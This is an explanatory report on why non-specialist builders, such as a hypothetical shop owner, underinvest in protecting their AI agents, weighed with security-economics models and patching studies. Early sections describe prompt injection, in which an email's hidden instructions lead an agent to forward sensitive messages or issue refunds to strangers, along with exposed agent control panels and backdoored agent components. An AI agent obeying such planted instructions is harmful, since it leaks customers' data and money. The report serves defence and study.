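# Why people who build AI automations underinvest in defenses against attacks they have never seen

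## Non-specialist builders, their agents and the attacks they have not met

An AI agent is an AI model with tools and permission to carry out several steps toward a goal. It can read a mailbox, look up an order, write a reply and send a refund on its own. Shopkeepers, office staff, teachers and hobbyists now set up such agents, and many leave out available protections. They underinvest when they put less money and time into protection, or give up less convenience for it, than the expected harm avoided would justify. The reasons are only partly technical, and also include how people judge a danger they have not yet experienced, what they conclude from a year without an attack, who bears the harm when something goes wrong, and how much trouble the protection is.

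### Who the builders are

A non-specialist builder is someone who sets up AI automations or AI-written apps, for themselves or for others, without training in security. Non-specialists were writing software before AI. Ko, Abraham and colleagues (2011) observed in *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* that people with expertise in other fields write most programs. *AHA! Strategies for Gaining Insights into Software Design* (2024) cites an estimate of 80 million people using computers at work in 2005, compared with fewer than 3 million professional programmers, though not all of the 80 million programmed. Much of the research on non-specialists dealt with spreadsheets, where a mistake usually produces a wrong number, whereas an AI agent can hold passwords, spend money and receive messages from strangers.

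AI models have also widened what such people can make. In "vibe coding", someone describes the software they want in ordinary language and leaves most of the code to an AI model. According to Jha and colleagues in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), vibe coders include both professional developers and non-programmers who build apps by conversation on platforms such as Bolt and Replit. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a primary-school teacher in Romania who built an app for managing school trips, and *Vibe coding for clinicians* (2026) offers a framework for medical staff who want to build health apps this way. Small-business owners are building tools too. Lina Ochman, who heads the AI company Anthropic's work with small businesses in the United States, describes workshops for more than 1,000 owners and operators in *What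 1,000 small business owners taught us about AI* (2026). One of them, a trailer manufacturer, built a tool to reconcile a newly acquired factory's records in about 15 minutes. This is a company's account of people who came to learn its product, so it shows that such builders exist but not how common they are.

Non-specialist builders differ from ordinary users in the task they do. In *Human Factors in Security Research*, Kaur, van Eeten and colleagues (2021) sorted a decade of studies by what the participants were doing rather than who they were. They classed people who build and run systems for others as experts, and people who only use those systems as end users. By that definition, the teacher with the school-trips app does expert work, because other people depend on what she sets up, but she lacks the prior knowledge that Kaur and colleagues attribute to experts. Of the 557 studies they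 found, 509 dealt with end users and 48 with experts, and neither group matches her well. Applying findings about either consumers or professional developers to her is an inference, because consumers with similar training do a different task, and professional developers do a similar task with more training.

It may also be misleading to say that such a builder "left out" a safeguard, because the builder may never have known there was a choice. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) points out that when an AI model leads the development, it may make security decisions along the way without explicit human design or review.

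### A shop owner's agent

Suppose the owner of a small shop connects an agent to the shop's email, customer list and payment account. The agent answers questions about orders, sends refunds and chases late invoices. It runs on a computer in the back room, and she can open its control panel from her phone.

This setup is ordinary. Anthropic's *Claude for Small Business*, launched in 2026, connects an agent to accounting, email and PayPal. The owner can approve each plan first or let the work run from start to finish. According to the company's product page, *Claude for small business*, each connection takes one click, and most owners using it run businesses of fewer than ten people. The shop owner who runs her own version at home has more to look after, because the computer and the control panel are hers.

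Prompt injection is the attack specific to agents. An attacker puts instructions in material that the agent reads, to get the agent to follow them. This works because a language model receives its owner's orders and the contents of an incoming email as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates commands from data. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, describes an email from an unknown sender with hidden instructions telling the agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them. An attacker could email the shop in the same way to request the customer list or a refund to a stranger, without needing a password.

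Attackers can also use an older method and get in through the control panel. If anyone on the internet can reach the panel and it does not require a login, a stranger can read the agent's settings and change its orders. This has happened to users of OpenClaw, a popular agent program that runs on the user's own machine and takes commands through chat apps. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) recounts an investigation by the journalist Brian Krebs, who reported in March 2026 that hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were exposed to the public internet and were leaking files full of keys.

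A key here is a long password that one program uses to log in to another. Anyone who copies the key to the shop's payment account can use whatever access it gives without going through the agent. A stolen key to the AI model lets a stranger run up the owner's bill. Some of the harm from all three attacks would fall on the shop's customers, whose addresses and orders the agent can see.

### What protects the agent and what it costs

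A safeguard is any measure that makes an attack on an agent less likely or less harmful. Six kinds matter most for the shop, and each requires the owner to give something up.

Narrow permissions give the agent only the access its job requires. It might look up one order at a time but never export the whole customer list, or issue only small refunds. These limits also reduce what the agent can do, and for this shop the loss is large. The agent combines three properties that the researcher Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. A single injected instruction can then make the agent send private data to an outsider. A rule of thumb from Meta allows an agent that works without human approval only two of the three. The Frontier Model Forum suggests restricting an email agent to mail from trusted senders,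 or to approved recipients. But a shop's new customers are strangers, and an agent that cannot read or answer their mail loses much of its usefulness.

Isolation means running the agent where it can reach little else: on a separate computer, under a restricted user account, or in a sandbox, a walled-off area of the machine. The owner has to spend time setting this up and moving files in and out. Zheng and colleagues add that an attacker can still steer a sandboxed agent into misusing whatever is in the sandbox with it. Here, that has to include the mailbox and the payment account.

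Login protection covers strong passwords and two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password and adds a few seconds to each login. Zheng and colleagues also advise closing the control panel to every machine except the one the agent runs on, so the owner could no longer check it from her phone. These measures don't stop the hidden instruction in the email, because the agent that reads it has already logged in.

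An approval prompt is an agent's request for permission before it takes an action. Each prompt interrupts the owner, and the interruptions increase with the agent's workload, so a shop that answers sixty emails a day, with a prompt for each, has sixty interruptions. The Frontier Model Forum warns that some users will click through without reading, which leaves only "the illusion of oversight". Some owners compromise by leaving only certain steps to a person. Ochman mentions a branding agency in New Jersey that automated everything from proposal to contract but still had a person send each email to a prospective client.

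Logs record what the agent did. They prevent nothing by themselves, and they are worth keeping only if somebody spends time reading them.

Updates fix flaws in software. According to Zheng and colleagues, one click on a crafted link could give an attacker full control of an agent running an OpenClaw version before 2026.1.29, and owners who did not update remained vulnerable. But updating causes interruptions, sometimes breaks a working setup and occasionally lets an attacker in. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* reports that a backdoored version of LiteLLM, a component many agent programs use to reach their AI models, was in a public software library for three hours in March 2026, and that there were nearly 47,000 downloads in that time.

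### New to everyone, new to the builder, or never noticed

An attack is unseen, as the term is used here, if the builder has not knowingly suffered it, whether or not others have. It may be new to everyone, known from other people's cases, or already suffered without the builder noticing. These situations are different enough that a theory that explains neglect in one may not explain it in another.

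When an attack is new to everyone, neither security professionals nor shop owners have a case to remember, so poor memory or inattention to the news cannot be why a builder lacks protection. Help Net Security describes one such flaw in Cursor, an AI coding tool that kept a list of commands it could run without asking. An attacker who had tampered with the agent's environment could make these harmless-looking commands deliver hostile code, and Cursor would run them automatically because they were on the list. Hardly any builder could have planned for that particular trick, but builders can use protection that does not depend on naming the attack in advance. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, recommends assuming that attackers will eventually get past the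 model's defenses and limiting what the model can do when they succeed. For attacks new to everyone, then, the question is why people decline this general protection against a danger that no one can yet describe.

Fewer agent attacks are hypothetical than a year ago. In December 2025 OWASP (2025) published a list of ten categories of risk for agents, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. Its survey, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, has since reached version 2.01. According to Help Net Security, the 2025 edition catalogued plausible threats, while the 2026 edition has entries from the public register of software flaws, vendors' warnings and breach reports for nearly every category. One case involved postmark-mcp, an add-on that connects agents to an outside service. Its makers released fifteen clean versions to win trust, then added a line of code that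 sent users' data elsewhere. OWASP has continued to publish quarterly round-ups of incidents through September 2026, and the one for April to June collects cases in which ordinary inputs, or access that a user had delegated, became a security hole.

So most of the kinds of attack that the shop owner has never met have already happened to someone. However, coding agents, whose users include many professional developers, make up 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, so applying their record to a shop is an inference. The OpenClaw cases are closer to the shop owner's situation. Some of the incidents are also not attacks on agents. SC Media's *AI-driven attacks target governments, cloud agents, supply chains*, an account of OWASP's first round-up of 2026, leads with a breach of Mexican government agencies by attackers who used AI as their own tool. And a documented case in a category is weak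 evidence of how often that kind of attack occurs.

It is unclear how often prompt injection causes harm. OWASP maps it to six of the ten agent categories, so it can lead to many kinds of failure, but the mapping doesn't measure how many it has caused. In OWASP's separate 2026 list for applications built on language models, practitioners ranked it first for the third year running, yet Infosecurity Magazine reports that it would have missed the top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP's explanation is that teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers seldom tried injection or victims seldom noticed it. Even if OWASP is right, that is no reassurance to a shop owner, who has no such team. The evidence is firmer for excessive agency, which means giving agents more tools, permissions or freedom than they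 need. In OWASP (2026), which announced the list's release, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity calls it the risk on which expert judgment and the incident data agree most clearly.

When an attack is known from other people's cases, information about it exists, but it may not have reached the builder or persuaded her to act. Zheng and colleagues propose three obstacles: warnings full of jargon, no clear statement of what to do, and too little skill to do it. They argue for these more than they measure them. Lack of awareness cannot be the full explanation. At every stop on Ochman's tour, people asked about privacy and security first. One question she lists is whether a malicious web page can hijack an agent that browses for its owner, so the people asking it had heard of the attack. It is still unclear how seriously people take a danger they have only heard about, and whether they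 would know what to do about it.

Builders can't learn from attacks they don't notice. An agent can forward ten messages to a stranger without crashing or showing an error. Zheng and colleagues observe that users rarely inspect the requests an agent sends on its own, so leaks take longer to detect, and that an attack through an agent with broad privileges can look like normal operation even in the logs. The shop owner may know the published cases well, but she has run her agent for a year without seeing anything go wrong, so she naturally concludes that it is safe, even though it has been attacked. If she keeps no logs, she may not find out even when a customer reports a fraudulent charge, since nothing connects the charge to her agent.

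## When too little protection is a mistake and when it is a reasonable choice

The shop owner may be wrong to think her agent is safe and still be right to refuse more protection, because protection has a cost too. A safeguard is worth having if

p × L × r > c

where p is the probability of a successful attack in a year, L is the loss from one attack, r is the share of the risk that the safeguard removes, and c is what the safeguard costs per year, including the owner's time and any usefulness the agent loses. The left-hand side is the loss that the safeguard prevents in an average year.

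Suppose, with invented figures, that the shop's agent has a 2% chance of being successfully attacked each year. Such an attack would cost the owner £4,000 and her customers £40,000. A safeguard that removes 80% of the risk would cost her £200 a year.

| Losses counted | Loss from one attack | Expected loss per year | Loss prevented per year | Gain after the £200 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The owner's only | £4,000 | £80 | £64 | −£136 |
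| The owner's and her customers' | £44,000 | £880 | £704 | +£504 |

If she counts only her own money, the safeguard costs £200 and saves £64, so skipping it is sensible. If she counts her customers' money as well, skipping it wastes £504 a year. Economists call the customers' share an externality, a cost of someone's choice that falls on other people. The US Council of Economic Advisers warned in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that such externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" by private firms.

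Customers can't correct this by avoiding shops with poor security, because they can't see how a shop has set up its agent. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a Bank of Canada paper, models firms that protect both themselves and their clients, when clients can't observe how much the firms spend on security. Firms in the model underinvest even though they can try to signal that they are careful.

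With these figures, the safeguard becomes worth £200 to the owner once she treats only about 21p of every pound her customers would lose as her own loss. She might do so out of conscience, for fear of losing their business, or because the law or an insurer makes her pay.

When a safeguard fails the private test, a builder can skip it without being biased or ignorant. A more vivid warning would change her mind only by making her overestimate her own danger or care more about her customers. She makes a mistake by her own standards only if she skips a safeguard that passes the test. At a 10% chance of attack, for example, the same safeguard would pass, because it would save her £320 a year for £200.

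### How much to spend in total

Builders can use the test to decide whether to add one safeguard. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a firm should spend on security in total, and their answer became a common rule of thumb.

They imagine a firm with one set of information to protect. The probability that an attack on it succeeds is v if the firm spends nothing more. L is the loss from a breach multiplied by the probability that anyone attacks, so the expected loss is vL. If the firm spends an amount z, the attack's chance of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm gains

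[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The best z is the point at which the last pound spent prevents exactly one pound of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra pound spent on security makes the information safer, but by less than the pound before, and that no finite sum makes it perfectly safe. They also assume the firm is risk-neutral, so it considers a certain loss of £80 and a 2% chance of losing £4,000 equally bad. They leave out catastrophic losses, for which risk neutrality is unrealistic, and assume the firm already has some security, so new spending has no fixed start-up cost.

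In the simplest case they consider, S(z, v) = v/(αz + 1), where α measures how much safety a pound buys. The best spending is then (√(αvL) − 1)/α, which is at most 25% of the expected loss and reaches that share when αvL equals 4. Across the two broad families of formulas they studied, the share never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, and is often well below that.

In one of the two families, the best amount to spend rises with vulnerability and then falls back to zero, because very vulnerable information is too expensive to protect. This result is less famous, but it may matter more for agents. The shop's agent has to read strangers' emails, so it may be nearly that vulnerable. If so, the shop owner would gain little from paying to make the agent harder to fool, and more from limiting what a fooled agent can do. This is an inference, since the model covers only spending that lowers the chance of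 a breach.

The 37% ceiling doesn't hold in every case. Kjell Hausken published the first counterexamples, though he changed several of the model's conditions. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, stayed much closer to the original. He started with the formula v(1 − z/b)^k, in which spending a fixed sum b removes the risk completely, and then adjusted it to fit the original conditions. The best level of spending could reach 50% of the expected loss, and close to 100% when he dropped a technical condition about the smoothness of the curve. According to *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), mathematicians have since extended the 37% result to a large class of formulas, but it can fail outside that class. The result remains popular with practitioners, and Active Cyber (2026), a trade site, calls the model a widely applied benchmark.

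For the shop, 37% of the owner's own expected loss is about £29, and 37% of the full expected loss is about £324. The £200 safeguard is above the first ceiling and below the second, which agrees with the simple test. But the ceiling and the test can disagree. A £600 safeguard that removed 80% of the risk would prevent £704 of losses, so it would be worth buying for everyone together, even though it would cost 68% of the full expected loss. The ceiling assumes that a firm can add protection a pound at a time to what it already has. Many non-specialist builders start with nothing and have to buy their first safeguard whole, so the simple test suits them better.

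### Herley's case for ignoring security advice

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research applied the same kind of arithmetic to ordinary computer users. He argued that people who ignored security advice, whom experts often described as lazy or ignorant, were acting rationally, because following it took more effort than the protection was worth. His examples were password rules, checking web addresses for signs of phishing (fraudulent messages and sites that trick people into giving up passwords), and browser warnings about a site's security certificate. Some of his premises apply to agents better than others.

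Herley begins with how rare victims are, using an estimate that phishing caught 0.37% of users a year. No comparable rate exists for agents, because the published incident lists count attacks but not the agents that nobody attacked. Successful attacks on agents may well be just as rare, but the case for protecting agents doesn't require such attacks to be common.

His next premise, that losses are small, is weaker for agents. He put US phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million people online. At the minimum wage of the time, 33 cents bought 2.6 minutes, so following any advice that took longer than that each year would cost people more than phishing did. But a phished password usually opens one account, while the shop's agent can reach the mailbox, the customer list and the payment account, so one successful attack can do several kinds of damage. This argument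 rests on what agents can reach, because there are no good figures for what attacks on them cost.

Herley also points out that banks absorb most of the direct losses. Major US banks promised to reimburse customers for stolen money, and federal rules limited liability to $50 for customers who reported the theft within two days. The shop owner has less protection, because a bank may not treat a refund as unauthorized if her own agent sent it using access she granted. The guarantees he cites also cover only money taken from accounts, so they would not help with a leaked customer list or the bill if a stranger used her AI model.

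However, Herley's argument doesn't depend on the banks. The $60 million is the whole loss, whoever bears it, and he finds that the effort of checking web addresses costs more than that. So the advice he criticizes fails even when everyone's losses count, whereas the safeguard in the shop example fails only the private test. People often cite Herley for both situations despite this difference. He also uses "externalities" mainly for indirect costs, such as the time people spend following advice, and not only for harm to others.

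The premise about effort carries over best. Everyone must follow security advice every day, but it benefits only those who would otherwise become victims. If an attack hits 1% of users a year and each victim loses ten hours, Herley calculates that a precaution should take no more than 0.98 seconds a day. In a separate example, spending one minute a day checking web addresses would take 365 minutes a year to avoid an expected loss of 2.22 minutes.

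Suppose that cleaning up after an attack on an agent takes 100 hours, ten times his figure, because the owner has to replace every key and write to every customer. At the same 1% risk she could justify about ten seconds a day, or one hour a year. Sixty approval prompts a day would exceed that even if each took her only one second. An hour spent once on narrowing the agent's permissions would break even in the first year if it removed the whole risk, and would be nearly free after that. So the larger losses from agents don't rescue every safeguard. They favor the kind that a builder sets up once, provided the agent can still do its job. (The calculation leaves out the customers' time, which would justify more effort.)

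Another premise is that much of the advice doesn't work. A strong password doesn't help if malware is recording what the user types, and Herley knew of no case in which a certificate warning had prevented harm. The record for agents is mixed. Two-factor authentication doesn't stop prompt injection, but a limit on refunds works whatever trick the attacker uses.

Finally, he argues that experts talk about the worst case while users respond to the average. If 0.37% of users become victims, the harm to a victim is about 270 times the average harm per user. He is right that the average is the proper measure for most decisions. But because millions of people ignore advice without apparent harm, he also infers that users understand the real risks better than experts do. That may be fair for passwords, which people had used for decades, but it is much less convincing for agents, which are new and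 can be attacked without the victim noticing.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested whether people make this calculation when they know the odds in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*. They invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account holding up to $5 of real money. They told each participant the risk of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk two-factor authentication would remove (50% or 90%). A program then "hacked" accounts at random according to those odds. The researchers timed the logins and estimated each person's wage to work out whether the extra step was worth it.

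Slightly more than half of the participants chose the option that was better for them, which is only a little better than tossing a coin. But their choices weren't random, since they used the protection more often when the risk was higher and took its cost into account. They also tended to repeat their first choice. They made their worst decisions when the risk was lowest and only cents were at stake, so people presumably made many of those mistakes by protecting themselves too much. Redmiles and colleagues conclude that users are partly rational, which is a weaker claim than Herley's. A real builder has a harder task than these participants because nobody tells her the odds of an attack.

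### What attacks cost British businesses

The *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), commissioned by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, has some of the best recent figures on losses. Interviewers surveyed 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025 and asked the 43% that had identified a breach or attack in the previous year what the most disruptive one had cost. The survey covers all kinds of cyberattack and has no separate figures for agents.

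| Perceived cost of the most disruptive breach or attack | All that identified one | Those that suffered an outcome, such as lost money or data |
|---|---|---|
| Median | £0 | £560 |
| Middle half of cases | £0 to £200 | £60 to £3,000 |
| 90th percentile | £1,500 | £10,000 |
| 95th percentile | £4,000 | £15,000 |

The typical attack cost nothing, but this doesn't show that protection is unnecessary, because the survey counts attempts as well as successes. An email that an employee recognized and deleted counts as an attack costing £0. Of the businesses that identified an attack, 88% experienced phishing, 51% experienced only phishing, and just 19% suffered one of the listed outcomes.

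The figures also happen to fit the invented shop. If 43% of businesses identify an attack in a year, and the worst one costs £4,000 or more in 5% of those cases, then roughly 2% of all businesses lose at least £4,000 to a single attack. This gives some support to a shop owner who declines to pay £200. But £4,000 is only the minimum for the most expensive 5% of cases, and the percentiles don't show how much higher the losses go.

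That gap matters because the expected-loss test uses an average, which a few very large losses can dominate. Suppose 100 firms are attacked, of which 95 lose nothing, four lose £5,000 each and one loses £500,000. The median loss is £0 and the average is £5,200. If the survey misses the firm with the largest loss, the average falls to about £200. DSIT stopped publishing average costs this year largely because costs are so skewed that the average depends heavily on which firms are in the sample. The survey therefore can't reliably provide the average that the test requires. DSIT also cautions that a median of £0 does not mean the harms are negligible.

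Undetected breaches add to the problem by making attacks look rarer than they are, since a firm that misses a breach would appear in the survey as not having had one. Among businesses with fewer than ten staff, 42% identified an attack, compared with 69% of large ones, and DSIT suggests that part of the difference may be that smaller firms are worse at noticing. The estimated cost per attack could be too high or too low, because an unnoticed breach may have done no harm or may have been leaking data for months.

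The effect of self-reporting is less certain. Most of the organizations that gave longer interviews didn't prioritize tracking what attacks cost them, and those that measured it usually looked only at staff time or insurance. They may forget hours of work or overestimate a memorable crisis. Firms that closed after an attack can't answer. The cost figures also cover only the business's own losses, so they include harm to customers only if it leads to a loss for the business. Among businesses that identified a breach or attack, 4% received complaints from customers, 1% paid compensation or gave discounts as goodwill, and 1% faced fines or related legal costs. These shares are low partly because most of the attacks failed, but they are consistent with firms bearing little of their customers' losses.

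Low uptake of a safeguard is therefore poor evidence of a mistake. In the same survey, 47% of businesses required two-factor authentication, and it's impossible to tell from the cost figures how many of the rest would have gained by using it.

### Who pays and what people remember

If builders respond to who bears the losses, an attack that harms them should change their plans more than one that harms someone else. A simple account based on memory predicts instead that any recent attack will make the danger easier to imagine, regardless of who bore the losses.

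*Hezah! Ransomware*, by Jardine, Leverett and Geer, compared these two kinds of attack in a 2020 survey of US residents. (The abstract reports 2,228 respondents and the data section reports 2,028.) Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so the owner of the device bears most of the cost. When a company loses its customers' records in a data breach, the company bears most of the direct cost, and the customers often get a notification and free credit monitoring.

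The researchers divided people into those who, in the past year, had experienced only ransomware (93), only a data breach (494) or neither (1,034). They matched victims with non-victims of similar age, sex, income, computer skills and other traits. They used six questions to score how much money, time and mental effort people intended to put into security. Past ransomware raised the score by 0.474 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.292 to 0.655). Past data breaches raised it by 0.056, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

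Memory alone doesn't easily explain this result, because both groups had a recent personal example to recall, but only the group that had borne the cost planned to do more. However, ransomware is also more vivid than a data breach, since the victim sees a locked screen and a demand for money, so a memory account that allows for vividness could predict the same pattern. A customer also can't do much to prevent a breach at someone else's company, and may reasonably see no point in spending more on her own security. The study supports the cost account over the simplest memory account, but it can't separate the effect of cost from those of vividness and control.

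Jardine and colleagues also recorded only people's intentions, not their actual security, and people often plan to be more careful and then aren't. Respondents reported their own attacks from memory, and with only 93 people in the ransomware group, an unmeasured difference between victims and others could have affected the results. A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean a better decision, since a person can spend too much on security after an attack. Finally, the ransomware group had already been attacked, unlike the builders this report is about.

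If the cost account applies to agents, builders will guard the key to their AI model before they restrict access to the customer list, because a thief with the key would run up the builders' own bill. This prediction is testable, but it is an inference from consumers to builders. The shop's position differs somewhat from a consumer's because the shop is the company that loses the records in a data breach.

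### When nobody knows the probability

These calculations require a probability of attack, which nobody knows for a new kind of attack. Gordon and Loeb admit that they have no simple procedure for finding the probabilities in their model. Herley complains that the data don't exist even for ordinary password attacks. A critic could say that the test is useless in the cases where builders need it.

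It is less useful there, but a builder can still use it to calculate how likely an attack would have to be for the safeguard to pay for itself. That probability is c / (L × r). For the shop's £200 safeguard, it is 6.25% a year, or one attack every 16 years, if the owner counts only her own loss. If she also counts her customers' losses, it is 0.57%, or one attack in about 176 years. She only needs to know whether the true probability is above, below or between these two numbers. If she thinks it is between them, her decision depends on how much she cares about her customers' money, and more research on attacks wouldn't settle it.

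The method works best for cheap safeguards. If changing a setting costs her £5 of time a year and removes the same share of the risk, it pays for itself at a probability of about 0.16%, counting only her own loss. She can be very unsure about the danger and still conclude that she should change it.

She can also reduce the potential loss, which she knows more about. With a daily limit of £100 on refunds, an attacker can take at most £100 a day that way, even with an attack nobody has invented yet. The limit will also block some legitimate refunds, but she can estimate how many from her own business.

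An owner whose shop would close after a £40,000 claim has good reason to pay more than her expected loss to avoid it, just as people reasonably buy fire insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. Gordon and Loeb note that a risk-averse firm should spend more than their model recommends.

This reasoning can justify almost any precaution if the imagined disaster is large enough, and a builder who accepts every such argument will run out of time and money. As Herley warns, attention to one danger comes at the expense of another. The owner should add up the time and money needed for all the safeguards she is considering and start with those that prevent the most loss for the least trouble. For some of the rest, the range of probabilities she honestly considers plausible will include the break-even point. Either choice is then reasonable as far as her own money is concerned, and a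 later attack wouldn't prove that she had chosen badly.

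## Patching and two-factor authentication before and after attacks

Nobody can tell the shop owner how likely an attack on her agent is. The dangers of out-of-date software and stolen passwords are much better known, and so are the remedies. Software makers issue patches to fix flaws, and two-factor authentication makes a stolen password much less useful. If people neglected protection mainly because a danger was unfamiliar, they should use these two safeguards far more than any defense specific to agents. Researchers have studied both for years, but mostly in firms and among professional administrators, so applying the results to non-specialist builders is an inference.

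### One flaw, one fix and one worm

In *Security holes... Who cares?*, Rescorla (2003) followed 891 web servers from the day a serious flaw became public until after attackers had built a tool to exploit it. The flaw was in OpenSSL, free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections, and it let an attacker take over the server. OpenSSL's developers announced the flaw on 30 July 2002. They released patches within minutes and a corrected version within about an hour, and the main open-source suppliers had their own updates ready within two days.

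Rescorla had learned of the flaw in advance, so he could start measuring at once. He found servers by searching Google for secure sites that matched 10,000 random dictionary words, and kept those that advertised OpenSSL. Twice a day he sent each one a message that was one byte too long. Patched servers rejected the message and vulnerable ones accepted it without harm, so he could tell which administrators had patched without asking them.

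| Time | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| 1 day after the announcement | about 84% |
| 1 week | 77% to 80% (Rescorla gives two figures) |
| 2 weeks | just over two-thirds |
| 27 days | 60% |
| 45 days, when the worm appeared | almost 60% |
| Projected level after the worm | 32% |

For the first month, this formula fits the data well:

V = 36e^(−0.11t) + 60

V is the percentage of servers still vulnerable, and t is the number of days since the announcement. The first term halves about every six days, so most administrators who were going to act did so quickly. The constant 60 is the percentage of servers that would have stayed vulnerable if nothing else had happened.

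On 13 September an administrator reported that a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself, had broken into his server through the flaw. The worm, soon called Slapper, tried internet addresses at random and added each captured machine to a network that could attack other systems, so some of the harm fell on strangers. A second wave of patching followed and also slowed within about three weeks. In November, Lemos (2002) reported in *Security holes aren't being filled* that three in ten of the affected systems were still vulnerable, close to Rescorla's projection.

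Rescorla inferred three groups of roughly equal size: administrators who responded to the announcement, those who waited until attackers were using the flaw, and those who did nothing. The second group is unlikely to have consisted only of people who missed the July announcement, because news of the worm spread through the same channels.

The worm raised the actual risk, so the delayed group's behavior doesn't necessarily show that they needed an attack to make the danger feel real. In the test for whether a safeguard is worth having, p × L × r > c, the worm raised p for every vulnerable server it could infect. Waiting also had a benefit, because patches can be faulty. The corrected version contained a new weakness that let attackers crash the server, and the developers had to issue two more versions by 9 August. An administrator who waited for the worm installed the better version and had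 to update only once. Some of those who patched in September may also have already been infected, since Rescorla tested for the flaw and not for the worm.

Administrators could also have removed the danger by switching off an old protocol that almost no visitor still needed. Rescorla found that they had done this on no more than ten of the 891 servers at any time. Effort is a poor explanation, because the change meant editing one line of a settings file. Rescorla suspects that administrators didn't know about this option, because more than 90% of the suppliers' warnings didn't mention that only servers using the old protocol were at risk.

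Who ran a server and how well they had maintained it before best predicted whether it would be patched. After 27 days, 71% of the servers on networks with one to four servers in the sample were still vulnerable, compared with 15% of the 69 servers at Verio, a large hosting company. Administrators who were already running the latest stable version fixed about 70% of their servers, while those on much older versions mostly fixed fewer than 10%. The 891 servers represent far fewer than 891 separate decisions, because some companies ran many of them. One hosting company, Alabanza, had fixed none of its servers before the worm and fixed all of them afterward.

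The shop owner who runs her own agent is more like the small independent sites than like Verio. If she used an agent on a company's platform, the company would install the updates, and it would matter much less whether she had ever seen an attack herself.

Heartbleed, another OpenSSL flaw, became public in April 2014. It let strangers read parts of a server's memory, which could include passwords and encryption keys. The biggest sites reacted fast, and a scan cited in lecture notes from NYU found only five of the top 100 vulnerable. Censys' *Heartbleed Bug Health Report* (2014) found that 5.2% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable on 16 April. According to the NYU notes, patching levelled off after about two weeks, with roughly 3% of the top sites still exposed.

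Much of the apparent improvement over Rescorla's 60% comes from a difference in what the researchers counted. Nearly all of Rescorla's servers had the flaw at the start, whereas the Heartbleed percentages include many sites that never had it. TechRadar's *Heartbleed vulnerability still affects 320k servers* reports that the firm Errata Security found 600,000 vulnerable servers when the flaw became public and about 320,000 a month later, or 53% of the original number. That percentage is only roughly comparable to Rescorla's, because some owners had patched before Errata's first scan and Errata thought its second count might be too low. Still, twelve years after Slapper, and with far more publicity, a large share of vulnerable servers stayed vulnerable for at least a month.

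### Patching in 2025

The telecoms company Verizon's yearly study of security breaches includes figures on known exploited vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists once attackers have used them. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that organizations had become slower at fixing these flaws. CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year*, which draws on the full study, reports that the patching data came from more than 13,000 organizations and gives the number of listed flaws that a typical one faced.

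| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Listed flaws that organizations fully fixed | 38% | 26% |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |
| Listed flaws the median organization had to patch | 11 | 16 |

Verizon describes the last change as a 50% increase in flaws, although going from 11 to 16 is closer to a 45% increase. Over the same period, the share of breaches in which attackers got in through a software flaw rose from 20% to 31%. Flaws overtook stolen passwords as the most common way in, for the first time in the study's 19 years.

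Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) blames the rise in break-ins through software flaws on slow and incomplete patching, not on attackers' use of AI. It notes that Verizon's figures cover incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, largely before the surge in AI-assisted searching for flaws, which it says will probably increase the burden of patching.

### How to read a survival curve

A median time to fix can mislead when it leaves out flaws that never get fixed. Suppose a firm has ten flaws. It fixes six of them, on days 3, 5, 8, 10, 20 and 40, and never fixes the other four. The median for the six it fixed is nine days, but six of the ten flaws were still open at the end of day 10.

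Analysts avoid this problem with a survival curve, which medical researchers use to track the share of patients still alive at each point after a diagnosis. Here it tracks the share of flaws still unfixed, so a lower curve is better. The curve starts on the day CISA lists a flaw. It begins below 100% (at about 86% in 2025) because organizations have already patched some machines by then, and it falls as they patch more. It drops steeply when they are patching fast and flattens when almost nobody is still working on what remains. The level of the final flat stretch is the share of flaws that organizations have, in effect, given up on fixing.

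Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* extends a curve that the company, which sells tools for finding and patching flaws, prepared with Verizon. It draws on about a billion records, each representing one listed flaw on one machine. Each year in the data runs from November to October.

| Days since CISA listed the flaw | Still open, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 61.5% | 70.7% | 60.0% | 68.1% |
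| 28 | 44.6% | 34.8% | 27.0% | 35.0% |
| 91 | 32.4% | 19.4% | 14.6% | 20.6% |
| 182 | 25.8% | 11.7% | 9.2% | 13.4% |
| 364 | 18.0% | 7.3% | 5.1% | 9.0% |

After the first year, when the list was new, organizations improved until 2024 and then slipped back to about their 2023 level. On the 2025 curve, the open share fell only from 9.7% to 9.0% between days 280 and 364. The last figures are probably a little too favorable, because Qualys could watch flaws listed late in the year for only a short time.

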